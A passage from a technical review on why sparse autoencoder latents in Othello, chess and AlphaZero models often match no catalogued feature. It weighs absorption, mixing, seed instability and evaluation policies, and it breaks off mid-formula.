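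The latents researchers have examined fit this. One person who trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT reported informally, without counts, that the middle layers had more latents for single squares and later layers had more for combinations of a few neighbouring squares. Single squares are still represented individually in some places, since Karvonen reports that OthelloGPT's raw MLP neurons do surprisingly well on coverage without any SAE.

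An SAE on the residual stream may not have a latent for a combination even if a neuron detects it. Several neurons can each detect a different pattern that makes F2 legal, and all push the model towards predicting F2. The SAE may then learn a latent for "F2 is legal", which fires when any of the patterns is present, like the legal-move latents that He and colleagues found in the last layer.

A latent's direction could help to separate the two cases. If an SAE has merely packaged two features at right angles, the latent lies in the plane of their directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. If a neuron computes the combination and writes a new direction into the residual stream, the latent should point partly out of that plane. Huben compared latents with probe directions one at a time and found that the closest were fairly similar but not identical, mentioning a correlation of 0.6.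 Packaging could explain that figure, since a latent along the sum of three features at right angles would have a similarity of 0.58 to each, but so could an SAE that had learned single squares imprecisely.

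## Are they real features the catalogue lacks?

In chess, a pawn can capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, a rule called en passant. The capture is allowed only on the next move, so two positions with the same pieces on the same squares can differ in whether it is legal. If a catalogue lists only pieces on squares, no combination of its entries can express that difference, and a latent for en passant would have no match. Karvonen and colleagues found such a latent by looking at a game that activated it strongly, though their list of strategic properties already included en passant.

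### Latents that gain a label when the catalogue grows

Other examples are less clear-cut, because the position does determine the property and the catalogue only lacks an entry for it.

| What the latent seems to detect | Source | Would a list of pieces or discs on squares miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has played on square 27 | Zhang | Yes, unless the list includes empty squares |
| At least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves | Zhang | Yes |
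| A rook threatens an enemy piece, wherever the two stand | Karvonen and colleagues | Yes |
| A move ends a diagonal check by creating a pin | Karvonen and colleagues | Yes |
| En passant is available | Karvonen and colleagues | Yes, even if it allows combinations |
| A corner disc is stable | Du and colleagues | Yes, unless the list includes empty squares |
| A disc elsewhere on the edge is stable | Du and colleagues | Yes |

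The latent for square 27 in layer 3 of Zhang's SAEs matches its label in the wider catalogue with an F1 of 1.000. In Othello, "nobody has played on 27" is true exactly when 27 is empty, so no score can show whether the model is tracking the moves or the board.

Single-square features can fit the endgame latent badly. Suppose one of the players always filled a certain corner on the move when the latent switched on. Black would own that corner only about half the time, so the latent would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5 for "black disc in the corner", giving an F1 of 0.67. If the corner were sometimes filled earlier or later, the F1 would be lower.

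Adding entries helps only if they are about as broad as the latent. Karvonen and colleagues' strategic list has twelve properties of the whole position, plus one for each square the opponent threatens and one for each square the player can legally move to. None of these is "a rook threatens something", so the rook latent would probably stay unmatched. The list does have an entry for pins, but it covers every pin against a king, and a latent for one way of creating a pin will miss most of them. The best latent for that entry has an F1 of only 0.33, not much better than the 0.25 for a model with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues report precision above 0.95 for the rook-threat and pin latents but no recall, so we don't know how many rook threats or pins of the right kind these latents miss.

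Disc stability is the weakest example. In layer 2 of one training run, the two highest scores Du and colleagues report, AUROCs of 0.950 and 0.948, are both for corners. Nobody can flip a disc in a corner, so "stable" there means only "filled". The latent that scores 0.948 also scores 0.907 on the next square along the edge, and its score falls steadily to 0.851 five squares from the corner. In Du and colleagues' program, a chain of stable edge discs has to start at a corner, so a latent that detected only the filled corner could show the same decline. Another latent, in layer 4, scores above 0.8 on 26 squares. Discs tend to become stable late in the game, so that latent may only track how far the game has gone.

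### Information about illegal moves

Most catalogue entries describe a position, while the rules of Othello connect a position to the move that follows. Cao and colleagues therefore asked whether illegal moves can be detected from OthelloGPT's activations. They replaced one move in legal games with an illegal move to a filled square, an empty square where it trapped no discs, or a square where only the opponent could have played.

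A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also predicted the broken rule, was correct 78% of the time among four options. It was least accurate on moves to filled squares.

The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next:

$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2$$

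The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in legal games. It then compares the average over the four moves starting at the suspect move with the average over the four moves before it. Unusually short steps count as a sign of an illegal move. On the raw activations, its AUROC is about 0.68. It does better on moves that trap no pieces (0.76) than on moves to filled squares (0.60).

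Cao and colleagues then measured the same distance between lists of latent activations. The AUROC rose to about 0.75 with the best of eight SAEs, a gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. They chose the best SAE using the same 500 games, so its score is slightly inflated. But with that many games, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of only about 0.02, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

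This is evidence that the latents carry information about how the game changes from move to move. It doesn't show that any of them represents a rule, because the detector combines all 8,192 latents into one distance and the researchers don't identify any individual latent. Ordinary disc latents might account for the result. A legal move always flips at least one disc, while an illegal move that traps nothing flips none, so the illegal move should change fewer disc latents and produce a shorter distance. Measuring the distance separately for matched and unmatched latents would test this explanation.

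A latent that fires only on illegal moves would also be hard to find with the usual methods. Researchers normally train and score SAEs on legal games, where it would never fire, so they would count it as dead. Cao and colleagues leave open whether pushing the activations towards "illegal" would change what the model predicts.

### What would show that a latent is a real feature

Because a plausible label can fit by luck, a convincing case for a missing entry needs three things:

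- **A stable description.** The same rule should fit at different activation cut-offs, and an SAE trained from another random start should have a latent that fits it too.
- **A prediction on new games.** The researcher should fix the rule in advance and then test it on complete games that played no part in writing it.
- **An effect on the model's moves.** Changing the latent's activation should change the predicted moves in the way the description implies, and the same change to an unrelated latent should not.

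The best latent for the en passant property predicts it far better than anything in the random-weights model. But Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether changing that latent changes the model's moves. Zhang ran such tests on other latents.

### Changing latents during a game

All six of Zhang's interventions use one 32-move game on the 6×6 board. Zhang changed the activations of chosen latents, let the rest of the model run, and recorded the probability of moves that the change should have affected. These are five of them:

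| Change | Layer | Moves measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "the last move was on 32" with "the last move was on 18" | 0 | Legal only after a move on 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| Switch off nine latents for an enemy disc on 8 | 4 | Legal only if 8 holds no enemy disc | 0.02% | 7.4% |
| Switch off "nobody has played on 19" for one turn | 0 | Square 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Switch off a latent with an eight-level tree | 1 | All legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% |
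| Switch off ten SAE latents for an enemy disc on 20 | 4 | Legal only if 20 holds no enemy disc | 20.0% | 34.1% |

The first four rows concern transcoder latents. In the sixth experiment, Zhang switched off an SAE latent for "nobody has played on 16". The probability of playing on 16 fell by more than 90% at all 14 points where that move was legal.

The swap is the most persuasive result because the labels correctly predicted losses as well as gains. Moves that were legal only after the real move, on 32, fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. A disc catalogue lists the contents of squares but not the last move, so an F1 rule would leave both latents unmatched. At least some unmatched latents therefore affect the model's moves as their labels imply.

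The evidence for the disc on square 8 is more mixed. Switching off nine latents made the new move much more likely, but the moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the model still behaved mostly as if the enemy disc were there. The same intervention had almost no effect in layers 2 and 3. Zhang suggests that later layers may recover the information or that other latents may carry copies of it. The control was also weak, because Zhang compared the nine latents with one unrelated latent rather than with nine.

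Switching off the latent with the eight-level tree improved the model's predictions. The probability it gave to square 7, which a player had already filled, fell from 19.6% to 6.2%. So the latent clearly matters at that point in the game. But this effect confirms the latent's label only if the label implies it, and that's not obvious for a label that mixes past moves, discs and flips.

Zhang describes the experiments as representative case studies and lists the narrow choice of games as a limitation. A more basic limitation for studying unmatched latents is that Zhang chose latents that already had labels. Some would be unmatched in a catalogue of discs, but Zhang's own catalogue describes every latent tested in the six experiments.

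### Latents that the predictions depend on

Another of Zhang's experiments does include latents without labels. For each layer, Zhang removed transcoder latents starting with the least active, and looked for the smallest set that kept the share of legal moves among the model's top predictions at about 99.5%. The last column here is the difference between the size of the set and the number that pass at 0.90:

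| Layer | Latents kept | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 150 | 219 | 72 |
| 1 | 205 | 38 | 185 | 20 |
| 2 | 743 | 67 | 437 | 306 |
| 3 | 301 | 23 | 258 | 43 |
| 4 | 265 | 10 | 201 | 64 |
| 5 | 800 | 2 | 494 | 306 |

In layer 5, only 2 of the 800 latents have an F1 above 0.99, and 306 do not reach 0.90. Some of those 306 may have had too little data for a tree. But layer 5 has only 213 live transcoder latents that Zhang didn't analyse, so at least 93 of the 306 must have had a tree and still not reached 0.90. The whole layer has 53 latents with an F1 above 0.99, and Zhang could remove 51 of them without losing the required accuracy, so the predictions don't depend on most of the latents with the best labels.

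In layer 3, by contrast, transcoder latents unmatched at 0.90 make up about half of those Zhang analysed but at most 14% of the set Zhang kept. Many of that layer's unmatched latents can evidently be removed without much harm to the predictions.

The 93 or more latents in layer 5 may not be real features missing from the catalogue. One reason for doubt is that Zhang always removed the least active latents first. If the 800th most active latent matters, the 799 more active ones stay in the set whether they matter or not. Zhang tested the set as a whole rather than each latent in it, and a different order of removal might have produced a smaller set.

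Even a latent that the predictions do depend on need not be one feature. Suppose a layer represents two features, with strengths *a* and *b*, along two directions at right angles. A dictionary could instead learn their sum and their difference:

$$p = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Together, *p* and *q* give back *a* and *b* exactly. If someone removes *q*, the best remaining estimate of both features is (*a* + *b*)/2. When only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, both appear to have a strength of 0.5, and later layers cannot tell which one it was. The predictions may then go badly wrong, though neither *p* nor *q* is a feature of the model. (A latent's activation can't be negative, so a real SAE would need one latent for each sign of *q*, but the same problem remains.)

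The example also weakens one of Zhang's arguments. The twelve dictionaries hardly change the model's accuracy, and Zhang concludes that any unexplained latents must reflect the model's representations rather than artefacts of training. But a dictionary can preserve every prediction and still divide the information differently from the model. This particularly concerns the transcoders, because their training did not separately require them to reproduce the output of the MLP they replaced, so a latent can be essential to the transcoder without corresponding to anything in the original MLP.

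### Concepts outside any human catalogue

A model that plays better than people may use concepts that nobody would think to put in a catalogue. Researchers have looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes recovered many human concepts from its network and that a method that used no labels also found several factors people could interpret. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that human players lack.

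Their method doesn't use an SAE. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches a tree of possible moves and replies, so a researcher can see both the line it preferred and the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that it prefers a line because of some concept, and look for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates the preferred line from a rejected one at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

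Here *z*<sup>+</sup> comes from the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> from the rejected one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* keeps the direction simple. As written, *v* = 0 would satisfy the condition, so the search presumably also requires some margin. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

This produced many candidates, and the researchers filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

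The other filter tested for novelty by comparing how well directions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, with 17,184 positions of each kind, could rebuild the concept's vector. It kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better, however many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The other 98% are not necessarily errors, because the filters also reject concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had already learned or that appear in human games.

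Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for those concepts. A solution counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
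| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 52 (46%). That is encouraging, but the later puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. There were also no puzzles for concepts the grandmasters had not studied, so we can't tell whether they learned particular concepts or just got better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The experiment with student networks is stronger in this respect because it included training on random positions.

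Schut and colleagues describe one concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop on g5 to provoke a pawn move before retreating to e3, while the grandmaster played to e3 at once. Another concept was about using space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for that concept before the lesson, but not in a new puzzle afterwards.

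Schut and colleagues linked the first of these concepts to known ones such as space and recapturing, and they say that the discoveries often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. This makes it hard to tell a missing catalogue entry from a combination of existing ones. If a concept consists of known ideas but strong grandmasters still have to learn it from examples, nobody is likely to write it down as a formula over catalogue entries.

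The evidence that these concepts affect AlphaZero's moves is also incomplete. For known themes from a labelled set of chess problems, pushing AlphaZero's activations along a theme's direction helped it solve more puzzles on that theme. The researchers don't report this test for the new concepts.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), emphasises that the researchers did not know in advance what the new knowledge was. Researchers also don't know in advance what an unmatched latent represents, and teaching could be a way to test one without a catalogue. A researcher could train a weaker model on positions where the latent fires and see whether it improves more on new positions of that kind than a model trained on random positions. Neither Zhang nor Karvonen and colleagues tried this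 with their latents.

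## Are they errors of the dictionary?

Some latents are errors of the SAE and would stay unmatched even if the catalogue listed every feature of the model. Synthetic data are best for studying how such errors arise.

### Mixtures, duplicates and leftovers

A mixture is a latent whose direction contains parts of several features. It can arise when an SAE has too few active latents. One toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* uses five planted features, with about two active at a time. The SAE has only 1.8 active latents on average. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four included some of its direction. When it tended not to occur with them, they included a negative amount of its direction. When there was no correlation, the latents did not mix. This makes sense because an SAE with no latent to spare for a feature can still reduce its average error by including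 part of that feature's direction in the latents for features that usually accompany it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that mixing also lowers reconstruction error when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

Discs on neighbouring squares are probably correlated in Othello, so the number of active latents should matter there too, but nobody knows the right number. Zhang found that changing the weight of the sparsity penalty had almost no effect on how many latents were active. Each layer settled at its own number, from about 10 in one transcoder to 256 in the last SAE. Zhang calls these numbers natural levels, but they may not equal the number of features active in the model.

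Duplicates are latents for the same feature. Under the standard penalty, two latents with the same direction and activations of 0.5 each incur the same penalty as one with an activation of 1, so removing the extra one does not lower the loss. Zhang's penalty counts active latents, so duplicates increase it, but only slightly if they rarely fire. The latent with 29 duplicates fires only at the end of a game. A duplicate normally matches whatever the original matches. But if two latents split a feature's occurrences evenly, each has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and both may go unmatched.

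The 617 latents that Zhang analysed in the layer 0 SAE have only 312 different decision trees. Either the 310 latents that match at 0.90 include many duplicates, or most of the other 307 ended up with the same few trees. The second would suggest that the descriptors barely helped to predict those 307 latents. Those latents would then be good candidates for dictionary errors, because a first layer can compute little that 700 descriptors of the moves and the board would miss entirely.

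Poor training can also leave latents that never became useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many nearly dead latents, which still fired occasionally, in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs when only 15 latents were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, while a Matryoshka SAE's first few latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. The researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor solution. In a board-game test, such latents could count as live but match no known feature.

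Other latents may keep much of their random starting direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the training loss levels off early, while the directions are still close to where they began. The researchers therefore trained SAEs on language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs frozen, or nearly frozen, at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. So the fact that people can describe a latent is weak evidence that training found a feature.

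### Absorption

Absorption occurs when one feature, the child, is present only if another, the parent, is present. In chess, "a knight is giving check" is a child of "the player to move is in check". Suppose the model represents check with a unit vector *a* and a knight check with an orthogonal unit vector *b*. Its activations contain *a* for most checks and *a* + *b* when a knight gives the check.

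An SAE could learn one latent for *a* and another for *b*. But it could also learn a knight-check latent along *a* + *b*, and switch the general check latent off whenever a knight gives the check. A ReLU encoder can do this by subtracting the amount of *b* from the amount of *a*, which leaves 1 for other checks and 0 for knight checks. The table assumes that a knight gives check in 20 of every 100 positions with a check:

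| Over 100 positions with a check | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the check latent fires | 100 | 80 |
| Positions where the knight-check latent fires | 20 | 20 |
| Total number of firings | 120 | 100 |
| Total activation | 120 | 108 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| F1 of the check latent for "in check" | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Absorption lowers the loss whether the penalty counts firings or sums activations. It also needs no extra latent, whereas a latent for a pair of discs is an extra one if each disc can appear alone.

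The check latent now means "in check, but not from a knight", which the model does not represent as a feature. If the catalogue lists only check and a match requires an F1 of 0.90, this latent goes unmatched, as does the knight-check latent, whose F1 for check is 0.33. If the catalogue also listed knight check, a decision tree could fit "check and not knight check" perfectly. The check latent would then count as matched, even though its gap comes from the SAE.

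Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this with four planted features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever both were present, and the latent for feature 1 took on the directions of both features. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

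The researchers also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, a latent for words that start with "S" has an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. It fires about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would, which makes up for the component's small size. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

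Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues think their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place.

Many board-game features imply a more general one, so absorption can occur. In Othello, for example, a move is legal only if its square is empty, and every stable disc is also a disc. But absorption doesn't always happen, since one chess SAE has a latent that detects check in general with an F1 of 1.00. Nobody seems to have measured how common absorption is in SAEs trained on board-game models.

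### How often latents fail when the catalogue is complete

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark includes the conditions that cause mixing and absorption. Of its 16,384 planted features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Siblings are never active together, and features across the whole set are also correlated. Feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million inputs, varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45, and repeated each setting with five seeds.

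Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1 per latent, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly, landing in the middle on both measures. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed best but had poor F1 scores. In a variant with deeper family trees, standard ReLU SAEs did poorly on both measures. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

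Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974. A weighted sum of the activations was therefore enough to detect these features, but the SAEs did not learn equally good detectors.

An F1 of 0.88 is just below Zhang's threshold of 0.90, so a latent with the average score would go unmatched even though the catalogue is complete. But it would probably pass on a balanced sample. If its precision and recall are both 0.88 and the feature is present in 1% of inputs, its F1 on balanced data is 0.94. We also can't tell from the average what share of latents fail, because it could come from many slightly imperfect latents or from a few useless ones.

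An SAE can reconstruct activations better while detecting features less well. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, made the matching-pursuit SAEs explain more of the variance but detect the features less well. They were using accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the activations.

The failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are much larger, even though each SAE had the right number of latents (3,200) and the right average number of active ones (20). The data had 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature was equally common, and in the other, some were thousands of times more common than others. The three types that recovered almost nothing were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, but the experiment also included a fourth, TopK:

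| SAE type | Features recovered, equally common | Features recovered, unequally common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. The researchers think TopK did better because it allows exactly the same number of active latents on every input, which reduces the number of alternative solutions that training can reach. When some features were more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features.

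A recovery rate of 7% to 9% means that at most 288 planted features were recovered. If one latent matched each of them, more than 2,900 of the 3,200 latents would match no planted feature closely, though some of those might be dead. Errors alone can therefore produce a larger unmatched share than the 50% in Zhang's SAEs. The TopK result shows that such errors are not inevitable.

This test is probably harder than Othello in that its features overlap more. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data. The 6×6 Othello model has 128 dimensions and may represent far fewer features, so its features could overlap less.

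### What near-lossless accuracy can show

Zhang argues that dictionary errors cannot explain the unmatched latents in the thesis, because replacing the model's activations with the dictionaries' sparse reconstructions barely changes its accuracy. In a large language model, the same replacement usually makes the predictions noticeably worse, so an odd latent might come from the SAE's design, too little training or the model itself. Zhang chose a small model to remove this ambiguity.

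The training objective makes this argument stronger than it would be for an ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE lowers its loss by reconstructing any part of the activations, including accidental overlaps that the model never uses. Zhang's loss contains only the error in predicting the next move and the number of active latents, so a latent that fires without improving the predictions raises the loss. At least one kind of poor training also lowered accuracy. When Zhang used an optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, too many latents died and accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 98.4%.

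The synthetic results do not directly refute the argument. Those SAEs learned to reconstruct activations, and in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* they left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Also, no model used the planted features to make predictions. Nobody seems to have tested Zhang's objective on data with planted features.

Zhang's conclusion still doesn't follow, because absorption can leave every prediction unchanged. In the chess example, the reconstruction is exact with either pair of latents. Absorption would lower Zhang's loss, since it needs 100 firings instead of 120. A dictionary with perfect accuracy could therefore contain many latents with gaps that the model's own features don't have.

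Accuracy is also a poor test of latents that it doesn't depend on. Zhang's transcoders have 7,907 live latents, but the sets that Zhang kept after removing the least active ones, one layer at a time, contain only 2,605. The other 5,302 could all be errors without changing accuracy much. The test is coarse too, because it checks only whether the model's top choices are legal, not how the model divides probability among them.

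### Does the latent come back with another seed?

Another way to look for errors is to train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights. If a latent is an accident of one run, it should not appear in the others. This test needs no catalogue, so it also works for latents without a label.

Huben trained the SAE that gave the 9 out of 180 result ten times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the games. The detectors with an AUROC above 0.9 kept appearing on the same squares, mainly the corners and the ring around the four centre squares. Players can reach that ring from the start of the game, and discs in the corners never flip. The corners were also the only squares with detectors for disc colour.

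Those detectors were not accidents of one run. But the experiment counted only latents that matched the catalogue, so we can't tell from it whether the unmatched ones recurred too. The results also suggest that easily learned properties recur more often, which would put rare or complicated features at a disadvantage.

In language models, many latents do not reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

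Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. They counted a latent as present in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called it stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. They also tried other types of SAE:

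| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs, but that share levelled off at about 8%, so too little training cannot explain all of the instability. Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The test also distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, for which few latents were stable.

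### Why repetition doesn't settle it

A real feature can fail the seed test. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They are crowded together, and an SAE can cover the plane with many different sets of latents, so each run found the plane but divided it differently. Othello may have a mild version of this problem, because the three possible contents of a square need only two directions.

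An error can also pass the test. Training starts from a random point, but the loss and the data are the same in every run. If absorption lowers the loss in one run, it lowers the loss in all of them, so the same gap can recur. The mixtures in *Sparse but Wrong* are also systematic, because the correlation between two features determines whether the latent for one includes a positive or a negative amount of the other.

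Comparing directions can also miss these errors. In the chess example, the check latent has the direction *a* with or without absorption, because only its encoder changes. The similarity between its two versions is therefore 1.00, even though the one with absorption misses every knight check. The knight-check latent changes from *b* to the direction of *a* + *b*, and those directions have a similarity of 0.71, just above the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require. Both latents would count as repeated across two runs even if only one run had absorption. Running both versions on the same positions and comparing when the latents fire would reveal the difference.

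The most stable types of SAE are also not clearly the ones that find the most real features. Standard ReLU SAEs were the most stable on GPT-2 but did poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test with deeper family trees. TopK was among the least stable on GPT-2 but recovered the most planted features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. These experiments used different data, so the comparison is loose. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main test, the average scores of most types hardly varied across five seeds, though none came close to perfect detection.

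The seed test has hardly been applied to Othello. Zhang reports one SAE and one transcoder for each layer, so we don't know which of the unmatched latents would appear again with a different seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which uses a similar training method on a language model, reports that its results were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds.

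## How should a score treat latents it cannot name?

Researchers cannot yet sort most unmatched latents into real features and errors, so anyone who scores an SAE has to choose what to do with them. These are the main options:

| Policy | What raises the score | How someone could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unmatched latents | A good detector for each catalogued property | Add thousands of latents and keep whichever happen to match |
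| Count them as failures | A high share of latents that match | Delete unmatched latents after training, or duplicate matched ones |
| Report a range, from "all wrong" to "all right" | A high share of latents that match, which lifts the lower end | Delete or duplicate latents in the same way |
| Judge the SAE by what people can do with it | Success at a chosen task, such as changing one fact in the model's activations | Learn one latent for each whole situation in the task |

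Researchers can easily raise an SAE's measured precision by deleting its unmatched latents. In the earlier example, SAE B had 300 matched latents out of 1,000, so deleting the other 700 would raise its precision from 30% to 100% without improving any latent. The damage would show in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions, so researchers should report the quality of one of these alongside any share of matched latents.

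Chanin and Garriga-Alonso catch duplicates by finding the planted feature closest to each latent, counting how many different features appear, and dividing by the number of latents. On board games, where thousands of latents share 128 disc properties, this ratio would be useful only if researchers applied it to the matched latents alone.

A range shows the uncertainty better than a single score, but it is often too wide to rank anything. If all the matches are correct, Zhang's SAEs would score 50% to 100% at an F1 threshold of 0.90 and the transcoders 67% to 100%, so the transcoders' range lies entirely within the SAEs' range.

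Researchers could narrow a range by testing a random sample of the unmatched latents. Suppose half of an SAE's latents are unmatched, and careful tests show that 40 out of a sample of 100 detect real features. The share of real features among the unmatched latents, α in the earlier correction, is about 0.40, and the SAE's true precision is about 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.70. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. Each SAE needs its own sample because α differs between SAEs. The estimate will be too low if the tests miss some real features.

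### Comparing an SAE with a supervised dictionary

We can judge an SAE by what people can do with it, without naming every latent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) take this approach on a small language task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that do this, which rely on three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

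The researchers build a supervised dictionary, which has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{recipient = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average gives an approximation of any activation. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, the researchers subtract one vector and add another. This dictionary shows what is possible when someone knows the right attributes, and they compare SAEs with it in three ways:

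- **Approximation.** They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct name survives. They also remove the reconstructions and check that the preference disappears.
- **Control.** They change one attribute by removing a latent and adding another from a sentence where only that attribute differs. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does with the real activations from the other sentence.
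- **Interpretability.** They check whether latents match an attribute value, or a combination of values, with an F1 above 0.8.

Standard ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on approximation but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both tests. Many latents had clear interpretations, though Makelov and colleagues call that part of the work exploratory.

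In one version of the control test, the researchers choose the latents with the highest F1 for the attribute values they want to change. In the other, they ignore labels and choose whichever latents bring the activation closest to the target. The gated and TopK SAEs did especially well in the second version. Some useful latents may therefore have poor labels, although the researchers also have more freedom in that version because they can choose new latents for each edit.

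The SAEs split the order of the names into ten or more latents with no clear meaning, each active on a small and mostly separate group of sentences. Each latent has low recall for the order, so an F1 rule would leave it unmatched. But an edit can still work if it replaces whichever of these latents is active, and the SAE would get credit for that on the control test.

### How someone could game the control test

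Suppose an SAE had one latent for every combination of recipient, giver and order, about 100,000 in total. Replacing one latent with another would make any edit succeed, but only by overwriting everything the activation contained about the sentence.

Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of latent *i* is:

$$w_i = \frac{f_i d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\|\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2}$$

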